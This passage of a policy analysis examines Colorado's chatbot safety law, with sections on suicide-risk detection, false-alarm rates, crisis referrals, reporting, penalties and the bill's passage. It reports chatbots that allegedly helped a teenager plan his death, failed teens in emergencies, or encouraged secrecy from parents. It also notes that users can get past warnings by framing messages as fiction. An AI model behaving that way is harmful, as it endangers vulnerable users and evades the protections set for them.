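As with sexual content, a classifier has to assess more than one message at a time. If a user writes that she has given her dog to her cousin, the message looks harmless unless it is considered with the hopeless messages she sent the night before. The draft rules would require companies to explain how they handle implicit signs and risk that grows through repeated interactions.

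The operator has to keep some record across conversations to recognize repeated signs, and across characters on an app like Character.AI. This could conflict with another part of the draft, which would turn off a minor's chatbot's memory of past sessions by default. But the draft lets companies keep data for the minimum period required by a safety obligation, including safeguarding a minor, so a company could keep a short record of risk flags without letting the chatbot use old conversations to act like a friend.

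Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a user is at risk, because a lonely teenager may express her own despair through a character, while a novelist may write the same sentence about an invented person. If the system treats all fiction as harmless, users can get around its safeguards by saying they are writing a story. Adam Raine's family alleges that he got past ChatGPT's warnings this way. A sensible rule is that if a user has shown warning signs when speaking as themselves, the chatbot should still take those signs into account after the conversation turns to fiction.

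Once the system detects a risk, the company can rely on a model trained to answer such messages with care, or pass the conversation to a model that reasons for longer before replying, as OpenAI began doing in September 2025. A good answer takes the person seriously, asks whether they are safe now and encourages them to contact somebody they trust. A chatbot can fail by agreeing that things are hopeless or by giving a stock refusal that a desperate person reads as rejection.

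The referral can be part of the chatbot's reply or a separate panel in the app. A panel is more dependable, because ordinary software shows it whenever the classifier's score passes a threshold, whereas a language model may leave out the phone number or get it wrong. But a user can close a panel. The panel should also include a text line, because a child who shares a bedroom may not be able to call without being overheard.

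A company can escalate a case only if it can reach someone. It may have no name or address for a person who chats without an account, and a small operator may have no staff working overnight. These limits matter less for steps that software can take within the conversation at any hour, such as ending a role-play and repeating the referral.

### Why there will be many false alarms

Few users are at risk in a given week, so even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones, as with age prediction. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

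One possible guide to the detector's accuracy is the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, a short questionnaire that the draft rules list as an evidence-based method. Lisa Horowitz and colleagues (2012) tested it on 524 patients aged 10 to 21 in children's emergency departments. It identified 96.9% of those who were at risk according to a much longer questionnaire, and classified 87.6% of the others as not at risk.

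If a chatbot's detector were equally accurate, it would find 1,454 of the 1,500 people and miss 46. It would also wrongly flag 12.4% of the other 998,500, or about 123,800 people. Only about 1 flag in 86 would be correct. The other rows of the table use the same detection rate but a lower false-alarm rate.

| Users without signs whom the detector clears | People it wrongly flags | Share of flags that are correct |
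|---|---|---|
| 87.6% (the questionnaire's rate) | 123,814 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 59% |

The questionnaire's rates are only a stand-in for a chatbot classifier's, because patients answered its questions directly, while a chatbot company's software usually has to infer risk from whatever a user writes. To show that its classifier works, a company therefore has to test it on chats and can't rely only on the fact that clinicians have validated the questionnaire used as the basis for the labels.

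A classifier that checks every message also has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a user sends 100 harmless messages a week. If the errors are independent, the user has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm in a given week (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Across the 998,500 users, that would be about 95,000 people a week.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the company does in response. An unneeded hotline number takes only a few seconds of someone's time, so a company can show it often. If a reviewer instead spent five minutes on each flagged person, the detector in the first row would require about 260 full-time reviewers for every million users, and the one in the last row about five. A stranger would also read a private conversation after every false alarm. A company should therefore require much stronger evidence before it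 alerts another person than before it displays a hotline number.

Detection can work well when specialists are available to respond. Akshay Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) built a system that flagged crisis messages sent to a telehealth company, including ones about suicidal thoughts, self-injury and domestic violence. In a month with 102,471 messages, it caught 98% of the crisis messages, and about two-thirds of the messages it flagged were real crises. The typical wait before a specialist looked at a crisis message fell from nine hours to around ten minutes. But the messages came from patients of a health-care provider that already employed crisis specialists, and most chatbot companies don't employ any.

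### How many users are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations that week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI used its own detection methods and warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. The 0.15% leaves out people who only hinted at a plan, so the true number could well be higher.

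Many more young people ask chatbots about their mental health in general. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). They found that 13.1% had asked chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, equivalent to about 5.4 million people nationally. Of those, 92.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. The survey didn't test whether the advice was good, and people may find an answer helpful because it agrees with them.

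Healthier Colorado, citing a study in the same journal, says that more than 40% of such young people were never directed by chatbots to professional help or crisis resources. This is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who asks how to calm down before an exam, for example, doesn't need a hotline. Colorado's protocol wouldn't change most of those conversations, since it applies only when the user brings up suicide or self-harm.

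### How well chatbots respond

Chatbots handle questions about suicide best when the risk of answering is clearly low or clearly high. In a separate study in Psychiatric Services (2025), McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinical experts to rate how risky it would be to answer each of 30 such questions. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, and never directly answered the very high-risk ones.

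The results were much less consistent for questions between the lowest and highest risk levels. In the high-risk category, just below the top one, ChatGPT gave direct answers in 78% of its responses, compared with 69% for Claude and 20% for Gemini. Gemini was the most cautious, but it also declined some harmless factual questions. The researchers used models from 2024 and sent each question on its own, so the study can't show how today's products behave after weeks of conversation.

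Products that offer companionship or therapy have done worse. Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenage emergencies involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. General assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time, and companion chatbots about 22%. W. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested 29 chatbot agents, many of them apps sold for mental health, with messages expressing increasing suicidal risk. None met the researchers' full standard for an adequate response, and 48% were inadequate by a looser standard. The chatbots often failed to give correct emergency contact details, which a simple referral panel could fix.

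OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in its own tests, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released in August. It also said that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. But the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few percentage points may reflect the grader as much as the model.

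Anthropic's results suggest that long conversations are still much harder than single messages. Anthropic reported in *Protecting the Well-Being of Our Users* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of test conversations with several turns. When the model took over real conversations that older Claude models had begun, sometimes badly, it responded appropriately 70% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. This test is the closest to the cases that led to the Colorado law, because the chatbot had to redirect a conversation that was already going wrong.

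Outside testers at Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab saw the same pattern. They reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI generally responded well to explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges, but often missed warning signs that testers posing as teenagers scattered through longer ones. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested and may well do better. To find out whether its protocol works, a company should still test it on long conversations, because good results on single messages have been a poor predictor of how chatbots respond in longer exchanges.

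### Whether people use crisis referrals

A referral helps only if the person follows it, and many don't expect to. Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues (2019) studied users of Koko, a mental health app, whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were "very likely" to use the crisis services that the app suggested. Those who were reluctant most often said that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

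The researchers also randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange that asked what was holding them back and responded to it, for example by explaining what happens when someone contacts a crisis line. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, the exchange increased the use of crisis services by 23%. The exact figure is uncertain because fewer than half answered and they reported their own behaviour. Companies could still try this cheap improvement, but Colorado's law would treat a phone number alone as an equally good referral.

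There is reasonable evidence that people feel better after calling a crisis line. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines. Callers were significantly less suicidal at the end of the call than at the start, and the 380 the researchers reached some weeks later felt less hopeless and were in less psychological pain than at the end of the call. But the study had no comparison group, and some people in a crisis would have improved without calling. Adam Hoffberg and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on crisis lines and concluded that it lacked high-quality evidence that the lines are effective.

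Evidence on hotline referrals is limited, partly because researchers can't ethically deny a suicidal person access to a hotline to measure its effect. Because a referral takes little effort, the evidence is strong enough to justify requiring one, but not to assume that a user is safe once the number appears on the screen.

### The main objection

Critics of referral laws can therefore argue that these laws let a company show the number and continue a harmful conversation. The known cases support this argument. The *60 Minutes* reporters who tested Character.AI could close the link to help and keep chatting. OpenAI stated in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, but the family alleges that it was also helping him plan his death.

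The suicide provision in the House version of the bill requires a referral and escalation, but it doesn't directly forbid a chatbot from encouraging suicide. Harmful responses come up only in the reporting provision, which requires operators to submit "any protocols" they have for preventing them. Under the August draft, this covers responses that encourage or facilitate suicide or self-harm, and companies would have to describe their filters, their training methods and how they deal with attempts to get around these safeguards. That information would be useful to a regulator, but the reporting provision doesn't require the safeguards to be good.

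A related gap is that a chatbot could show a child a hotline number and also encourage her not to tell her mother. The House rejected amendment L.015, which would have banned such encouragement, but the department's draft partly addresses the problem. When judging whether a company took reasonable measures against emotional dependence, the department would consider whether the company tests its safeguards against encouraging minors to keep their conversations secret.

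Ending any conversation about suicide, as some critics would prefer chatbots to do, can also be dangerous. A person who has finally told someone, even a machine, may take an abrupt ending as proof that nobody wants to listen. Talking about suicide doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of whether asking people about suicidal thoughts gives them such thoughts, and none found a significant increase. Humans asked the questions in those studies, usually for research or screening, so the finding supports having a chatbot ask a careful question more than having it hold an open-ended conversation.

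Defenders of the law can also point to the escalation duty, since a user who keeps returning to the subject is showing "repeated" indicators. Juliana Peralta told one bot 55 times that she felt suicidal, and a company that gave such a user the same response each time would have no real escalation procedure. This answers the objection well only if escalation has to change the conversation, not just enlarge the banner. The department could settle the matter by setting a minimum. For example, it could require a chatbot, after severe or repeated signs, to drop any role-play, keep the referral visible and limit itself to supportive replies that encourage contact with other people.

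### What companies already do

Some large companies go further than the law clearly requires. Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs of acute distress. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the conversation before contacting the parents by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI has said it may involve emergency services if it sees an imminent threat to life and can't reach a parent. It accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and considers this better than not alerting parents.

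In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a similar option for adults, who can name a trusted contact for the company to notify after human review. This fits the evidence on referrals quite well, because it doesn't rely on a suicidal person deciding to make a call. But users have to set it up beforehand, and the most isolated may have nobody to name.

Other companies have focused on how users are referred to crisis services. Anthropic uses a classifier that displays a panel of crisis services when a conversation suggests a risk, including when the user is writing fiction. Google announced in April 2026 that once Gemini had detected a possible crisis, the option to contact a crisis line would stay visible for the rest of the conversation. This addresses the problem of users closing a link and forgetting it, but doesn't address what the chatbot writes in its replies.

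Alerts to parents are the most contested of these measures. Like other parental tools, they help only families who know about the app and have linked an account. They could also put some children in danger, such as those distressed by violence at home. Human reviewers can reduce this danger by reading the conversation before contacting anyone, and by choosing a different adult or service when the parent appears to be the problem. Teenagers who know that a chatbot may report them might also confide in a product with weaker safeguards instead.

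## Reporting, penalties and enforcement

Outsiders rarely see what a chatbot writes to a suicidal user, so the state will rely mainly on companies' own annual reports to judge whether their crisis protocols work.

### The annual report

The Colorado General Assembly's House version of 20 April requires each operator to report:

- how many crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm
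- any protocols for preventing harmful responses on these subjects
- any further metrics that the attorney general considers necessary to judge whether the safeguards are effective and reliable

The August draft rules cite all four items by their numbers in the enacted law, so the Senate evidently kept them.

The report can't include personal information about users. The attorney general must post "data from reports" online, which probably means the figures but not every detail of the protocols. Holding some details back makes sense, since users could evade a detection system if they knew exactly what triggered it. But the act doesn't require operators to disclose trade secrets, so a company might refuse to give its detection thresholds even to the state.

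For the report, operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The Colorado Department of Law would accept methods that researchers have validated and tested for reliability. Its examples include the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth item of a common depression questionnaire, which asks how often the patient has thought about self-harm or being better off dead. A company could adapt one of these tools to chats by having clinicians apply its categories to a sample of conversations.

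The first report has a timing problem. Under the House wording, a report filed in July 2027 would count referrals from 2026, before the duties began. Under the August draft, the first report would cover calendar year 2027 but be due by 1 July 2027, halfway through that year. The final rules could fix this by having the first report cover only January to June 2027.

### Why a referral count is hard to read

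Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals, and 0.2% of each company's conversations involve a real risk of suicide or self-harm.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Conversations with a real risk | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Referrals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Referrals that were correct | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Risky conversations that got no referral | 100 | 190,500 |

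Company A offers help in 95% of the risky conversations but also raises 8,100 false alarms, while Company B offers help in fewer than 5% of the risky conversations. A reader who saw only the two counts would think the companies had performed equally well.

The count also depends on how an app displays the hotline number. An app that shows it after each of 55 messages may record 55 referrals, while one that keeps it on the screen throughout may record one. Neither the House version nor the August draft specifies whether to count only users in Colorado.

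The Colorado Department of Law seems to have anticipated some of this. In June, its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) asked the public which metrics would be "misleading or unreliable indicators of effectiveness". The August draft would require companies to report their total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users who were really at risk, and to place themselves in one of five size bands, from under 500,000 monthly users to over 10 million.

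These figures would show that Company A issues one referral per 100 conversations and Company B one per 10,000. But Company B would look more accurate, because 95% of its referrals were correct, compared with 19% of Company A's. Under the draft, companies would describe how they find and measure missed cases, but they wouldn't have to report a standard miss rate that the public could compare.

The most useful addition to the report would be an estimate of how many risky conversations a company missed. The company could get one by having trained reviewers check a random sample of conversations that received no referral. In a sample of 10,000, they would expect to find about 19 risky conversations at Company B and one at Company A. Because the reviewers would be reading private chats, the company would need to remove names and limit who saw them.

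The draft also requires figures on other safeguards. Companies would report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse. This would help outsiders judge how well age estimation works, though it covers only the mistakes a company discovers. For sexual content, companies would report how many complaints they received about minors, how many they confirmed, how many further cases they found themselves and how long they took to resolve complaints. Companies that search harder for failures will report more of them, so a low number could mean either that the product is safe or that the company didn't search carefully.

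Companies could reuse a report written for another state if they added whatever was missing. They would be assessing themselves, but the department could demand records or a demonstration to verify any part of a report, and the company would have 30 days to comply.

### Two AI laws in one part of the statutes

The chatbot act is in Part 17 of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against deceptive trade practices. Part 17 began with the 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Wilson (2026), in *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*, calls the effort to rewrite that law a two-year saga. The effort ended on 14 May 2026, when Governor Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and re-enacted Part 17. xAI had challenged the 2024 act in court some weeks earlier.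 Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the 2024 act never took effect.

SB 26-189 covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), the law drops the old act's broad risk assessments and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to challenge them. For example, if software rejects someone's rental application, the landlord must explain the decision within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for a human to review it.

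Unlike SB 26-189, the chatbot act regulates conversations whether or not they lead to a decision. A companion app would normally fall only under the chatbot act, and a scoring program that doesn't converse with users only under SB 26-189. A public chatbot that also helps decide whether people get loans could fall under both, unless one of the chatbot act's exclusions applied.

The two laws share a definitions section and take effect on the same day, and the department is writing one set of rules for both. It matters more to chatbot companies whether the laws also share SB 26-189's enforcement provisions.

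### How large the penalty is

The introduced bill set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The House raised this to $5,000 and counted each violating output separately, so 200 sexual messages to a child would have cost a company $1 million.

Official descriptions of the signed act don't establish whether it kept that penalty. The Colorado General Assembly's summary mentions no penalty. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note of 4 May included the $5,000 figure, but their final note on the enacted bill omits both the figure and the statement that a violation is a deceptive trade practice.

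Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) gives the penalty as $20,000 per violation, with no cap on the total. This is the general maximum under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, and SB 26-189 uses the same figure. A clause in the House version replaced the general maximum with a lower one of $5,000. If the Senate deleted that clause, the maximum would have risen to $20,000.

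This is the most likely explanation, but an omission from a fiscal note is weak evidence for it. The final note also lists the courts among the bodies that will have more work but never discusses them, so the staff may have cut too much. Companies should check the penalty in the enforcement section of the signed act rather than rely on a summary or press release.

A higher maximum penalty per violation wouldn't necessarily mean a larger total penalty. The general law counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction, and it isn't clear whether a chatbot's message is a transaction, so 200 violating messages to one child could count as one violation or as 200.

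| Penalty rule | Amount per violation | Total for 200 messages to one child |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill, if each message counts | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| House version | $5,000 | $1 million |
| General law, counting the child once | Up to $20,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| General law, counting each message | Up to $20,000 | Up to $4 million |

The House's counting rule would have removed this uncertainty for harmful messages, but it would have been less useful for failures that produce no output, such as not estimating ages or not filing a report.

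### Who can enforce the law

The attorney general is the main enforcer. Under the Consumer Protection Act, the office can investigate companies, demand documents and ask a court to order a company to change its conduct and pay a penalty.

Local district attorneys may also be able to bring cases, but this is less certain. In March and May, the legislature's staff expected that district attorneys might investigate some complaints, but they did not mention district attorneys in the final note. Under SB 26-189, only the attorney general can enforce the rules on automated decisions. The House version placed the chatbot penalty in the same section of Part 17, under the heading "Enforcement by attorney general", which suggests that legislators wanted only the attorney general to enforce the chatbot rules too.

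SB 26-189 also requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a problem before suing, except for knowing or repeat violations. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030. If it applies to the whole of Part 17, a chatbot company could avoid a first penalty by repairing its safeguards after the state complains. That is reasonable for a misplaced label, but repairing safeguards can't undo months of sexual messages to a child.

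A harmed family probably can't sue under the chatbot act. None of the official descriptions of the act mentions a right for individuals to sue. The 2024 act barred private lawsuits based on any section of Part 17, and SB 26-189, the 2026 rewrite of that act, gives individuals no right to sue. If the rewrite kept the bar's scope, the bar also covers the chatbot act.

Families can still sue on other legal grounds, as Juliana Peralta's parents did before the act existed. They can claim that a company was negligent, that its product was defective, or that it wrongfully caused a death. Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (2025) advised companies to prepare for lawsuits testing whether AI systems are defective products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida had allowed Megan Garcia's product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed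 to the extent that they concerned the app's design, but the case settled before trial.

The act might affect such cases indirectly. Colorado's product liability law presumes that a product is not defective if it met the state's applicable standards, and presumes the opposite if a breach of those standards contributed to the injury. Evidence can rebut either presumption. If courts treat a chatbot as a product and the act as such a standard, a family could benefit from showing that the company had no crisis protocol. But a company with a weak protocol that satisfied the act could use the same law in its defence.

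### Whether families should be able to sue

The best argument for a private right of action is that the state can't pursue every serious case. An attorney general also handles scams, data breaches and price-fixing, and may settle a chatbot case quickly or never open one. Families have a stronger motive to persist, and they often hold the chat logs. Penalties go to the state, whereas a private suit can compensate the people harmed. It can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may show whether it knew of a danger.

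The main argument against allowing private lawsuits is that the act leaves many terms vague. Lawyers could sue over every disputed reading of "technically feasible", and courts might disagree about its meaning before the attorney general had clarified it. If the law also set fixed damages for each message, a small technical fault could bankrupt a start-up. Companies might respond by excluding teenagers or making their chatbots refuse all conversations about feelings, even helpful ones.

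These objections apply mostly to suits by people who suffered no real harm. The legislature could have let families sue only over a child's death, serious injury or sexual exploitation, and limited them to compensation for actual losses. Only the attorney general could then have acted on missing labels and late reports. Companies would still have faced some uncertain claims, as they already do under product liability and negligence law.

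### Staff and money

The legislature gave the state no new money or staff to enforce the act. All three fiscal notes estimate no additional spending or full-time positions. The legislature's staff expect the Department of Law to collect, review and publish the reports within its existing budget. They also wrote in the March and May notes that the department would investigate complaints according to its priorities and available resources.

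Those two notes assumed that operators would obey the law and that few new court cases would follow. Cost estimates often make such assumptions, but this makes them a poor guide to how much work enforcement will take if companies don't comply. The staff also wrote the first two notes before the department drafted its detailed reporting rules. If 200 operators each filed a report that took ten hours to check, one person would need about a year to check them all. Testing whether a company's classifier worked as described would take longer and require technical skills.

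The notes forecast a little income from penalties and court filing fees but gave no amount. The penalties would count as damage awards, which are exempt from the revenue limit in the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights. A large penalty could bring in more than the state spends on the law, but the department would first have to find the staff to win the case.

### The rules so far

The act doesn't require the attorney general to make rules, but his office chose to because it thought companies needed clearer instructions, especially about the annual report. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) bases the rules on his general rulemaking power under the Consumer Protection Act and his powers over Part 17. The law firm Seyfarth was less sure that the rules would make compliance simpler. It wrote in the full title of *Colorado Releases Proposed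 Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that they "Create More Operational Work than the Statutes Suggest".

The August draft partly resolves the dispute over "technically feasible". The department would decide whether a company had done enough to prevent sexual content by considering whether competitors already used comparable safeguards, whether the company tested its own safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether it fixed the weaknesses it found. The possible safeguards include "choosing not to deploy" the chatbot, which comes close to Cynthia Montoya's demand that companies keep unsafe products off the market, though it is only one factor among several. For emotional dependence, the draft quotes the act as requiring "reasonable measures", which supports Wilson's account over the official summary.

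The draft also classes login streaks and badges as "points or similar rewards". A predictable streak could still be allowed.

In a cover letter to its October interim draft, the department promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed some of the revisions but objected that this promise didn't bind the department and left the key words undefined. He asked for at least 12 months between the publication of the final rules and the date companies must comply, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. He also asked the department to publish an estimate of compliance costs.

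Crenshaw is right that companies can't safely rely on the promise. Attorney General Phil Weiser must leave office in January 2027 after two terms, days after the duties begin, and his successor may have other priorities. The department can't postpone duties that the legislature imposed from 1 January, though it could more easily delay requirements that exist only in its rules, such as the additional figures in the annual report.

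The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay instead filed comments asking for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October. The rules were still a draft that day, and the Chamber did not expect the final version until shortly before 1 January.

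## How the bill passed and who shaped it

In the spring, parents who had lost children testified against the bill because they thought it was too weak. It passed anyway, with a coalition that changed from one vote to the next. The groups that asked for stronger rules in October were continuing the parents' argument.

### The votes

The tallies below come from the Colorado General Assembly's record of the bill.

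| Date | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | House Business Affairs and Labor Committee | 10 | 3 |
| 21 April | Full House | 40 | 24 |
| 5 May | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 11 May | Full Senate | 24 | 11 |
| 12 May | House, on accepting the Senate's changes | 48 | 16 |
| 12 May | House, on final passage | 42 | 22 |

In the first committee, all eight Democrats and two of the five Republicans, Representatives Brooks and Gonzalez, voted for the bill. The other three Republicans voted no, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026). Healthier Colorado celebrated the "overwhelming, bipartisan vote" in *Bipartisan Bill Combatting Harm of AI Chatbots Passes First Committee* (2026).

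Republican support in the House lasted less than four weeks. On 21 April every Republican who voted opposed the bill, along with two Democrats, Kyle Brown of Louisville and Jacque Phillips of Thornton, as The Denver Gazette reported in *Colorado legislature pushes AI rules targeting health care, therapy and chatbots* (2026). The roll call on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, *Colorado House Bill 1263* (2026), shows Brooks and Gonzalez among the 24 who voted no. The day before the vote, the House had raised the penalty fivefold and adopted the "technically feasible" wording. Brooks and Gonzalez may have thought the new version too strict or too lax, but the roll call doesn't record their reasons. It is also unclear why Phillips, who comes from the same town as Juliana Peralta, voted no.

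The Senate committee voted unanimously for the bill, with three Democrats and two Republicans in favour. Six days later, the full Senate vote split both parties, according to the Miami Herald. Democrats held 23 of the 35 seats and at least one of them voted no, so at least two Republicans must have voted yes, presumably including John Carson, the bill's Republican sponsor.

The House held its last two votes on the bill on 12 May. In the first, 48 members voted to accept the Senate's changes, but only 42 then voted for the bill itself. Some members evidently preferred the Senate's version to the House's but still didn't want it to become law.

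### The case against the bill

At the House hearing, nine people testified for the bill, six testified against it, six asked for amendments and one was neutral. The opponents included Juliana's mother Cynthia Montoya, two representatives of the Colorado advocacy group Blue Rising, and Keri Rodrigues of the National Parents Union, a network of parents.

Opposition had grown by the Senate hearing in May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026) for that hearing lists ten witnesses against the bill, eight in favour and two who wanted changes. Lori Schott, representing the group Parents Rise, now testified against it, as did two women from Mothers Against Media Addiction and a lawyer from the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that had sued Character.AI on behalf of Juliana's parents.

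Montoya had opposed the bill from early on. Before the first hearing, The Denver Gazette's *As parents claim some AI chatbots encourage teen suicide* included a passage about her and Juliana, which the paper removed after she made clear that she strongly opposed the bill. The words "technically feasible", which later became her main complaint, entered the text only on 20 April, so they can't have been her original reason for opposing it.

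A broader objection was that the wrong people had helped write the bill. Senator Byron Pelton, a Republican from Sterling, read the Senate a letter from Lori Schott and her husband, Avery, who live in his district. They wrote that technology companies had a say while grieving families were "left outside the door". Pelton, whose brother-in-law had been their daughter's school principal, was in tears as he asked his colleagues to listen to such parents.

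The Schotts also argued that a weak law could be worse than none, because it would give parents "a false sense of safety" and protect companies from liability. In Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was campaigning against a similar bill in Hawaii, said he feared that legislators would believe they had solved the problem and move on while children remained unprotected.

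Dylan Roberts, a Democratic senator from Frisco, told colleagues that amendments had removed so much from the bill that it was "meaningless". He said that leaving "technically feasible" undefined would give companies immunity. Lisa Frizell, a Republican from Castle Rock, agreed that chatbots were doing extraordinary harm to children but thought the bill excused companies, which she believed were responsible for controlling the software they create.

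Senator Matt Ball, a Denver Democrat, replied that the bill was imperfect but far better than existing law, which had no such rules. That is a good answer if the realistic alternative was another year without a law, but less so if a bad law makes a better one harder to pass. The law doesn't seem to have ended the discussion so far, since the parents were campaigning for a stronger one within five months of the signing.

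"Immunity" was an exaggeration, because families can still sue on other legal grounds, though meeting a weak standard could help a company's defence.

### The case for the bill

Healthier Colorado led the supporters. The Colorado PTA, the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative and the Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault testified for the bill at both hearings, so its support extended well beyond people with an interest in the technology industry.

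Alexis Alltop, Healthier Colorado's policy manager, made the main argument for acting quickly. According to Healthier Colorado, she said at the signing that with social media "we waited a decade" before recognizing the harm, and that Colorado would not repeat the mistake. The group's executive director, Joshua Ewing, told The Denver Gazette that he didn't want to stifle innovation and that lawmakers had to balance privacy against protecting young people. Representative Camacho said he asked a group of students touring the Capitol about his bill, expecting them to dislike it, but they supported the idea and many were worried about AI.

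Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, shared some of Montoya's concerns but, unlike Montoya, supported the bill, and he testified for it on 26 March. Earlier that month he had told Transformer that state attorneys general might lack the staff to enforce such laws alone. He had also called the rules on when a company must treat a user as a child a "technical loophole".

Other witnesses took a middle position and asked the House committee to amend the bill. They included Jefferey Riester of the Colorado Department of Law, which would have to enforce the law, and representatives of the state's bankers and hospitals, the Colorado Alliance of Boys & Girls Clubs, and the Kempe Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child abuse. The committee adopted four of the sponsors' amendments that evening without objection. By the Senate hearing, the Boys & Girls Clubs supported the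 bill, but the Kempe Foundation was still asking for changes, and Children's Hospital Colorado had joined it.

No chatbot company appears on the witness lists for the two hearings. The sponsors had consulted companies, however, which gave them another way to influence the bill, and Camacho told The Colorado Sun in February that he thought they were "open to it". That access must have seemed unfair to parents who had only a short time to testify, though sponsors of technical bills often consult the businesses that will have to follow them.

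### Amendments that failed

On 20 April the House rejected five amendments that would have tightened the bill. Representative Bradley proposed one and Representative Richardson the other four. Both are Republicans and voted against the bill the next day. Opponents of a bill sometimes propose tougher wording to make it harder to pass, but they may also sincerely want the changes.

Bradley wanted to ban "grooming behavior", which the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.011* defines as a pattern of interaction that builds a minor's trust to increase dependence. The definition's examples are encouraging secrecy, escalating intimacy, discouraging real-world relationships and "mirroring emotional language". The first three closely match what Juliana's parents and others describe. The fourth is much broader, because a chatbot that tells a sad child "that sounds really hard" is mirroring her language.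 The state would also have had to show that the chatbot built trust "for the purpose of" increasing dependence, which is difficult to prove about software.

Richardson's best-known amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.015*, dealt only with secrecy. It would have barred operators from permitting a chatbot to encourage a minor to withhold information from a parent, guardian or trusted adult. When it failed, Representative Slaugh tried to revive it. Colorado's House debates bills as a "committee of the whole", made up of all its members, and then votes on that committee's report. Slaugh moved to change the report to show the amendment as passed. The Colorado General Assembly's text of the motion contains the same wording as Richardson's amendment.

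That attempt failed by 23 votes to 40. There were only 22 Republicans in the House, so at least one Democrat supported it.

The ban had a practical flaw. A girl whose father hits her might ask a chatbot whether she should tell him that she has called a helpline. The safest answer may be no, but that answer would arguably have broken the rule. A short exception for a child's safety would have solved this problem. The amendment also made no allowance for technical limits, so under the House's penalty rule each reply that broke the ban could have cost the company $5,000.

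Richardson also tried to stop companies from profiting from children's conversations. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.016* would have prohibited them from using a minor's chats for targeted advertising, profiling or "any form of commercial monetization". The Colorado Privacy Act already requires consent for targeted advertising to minors, but a ban would have been simpler and stronger, since a lonely teenager may consent just to keep chatting. The other two terms were more troublesome. A company that studies how a child writes to estimate her age is arguably profiling her, yet the same bill required companies to estimate ages. Charging a subscription for a chatbot that remembers past conversations might also count as monetizing them.

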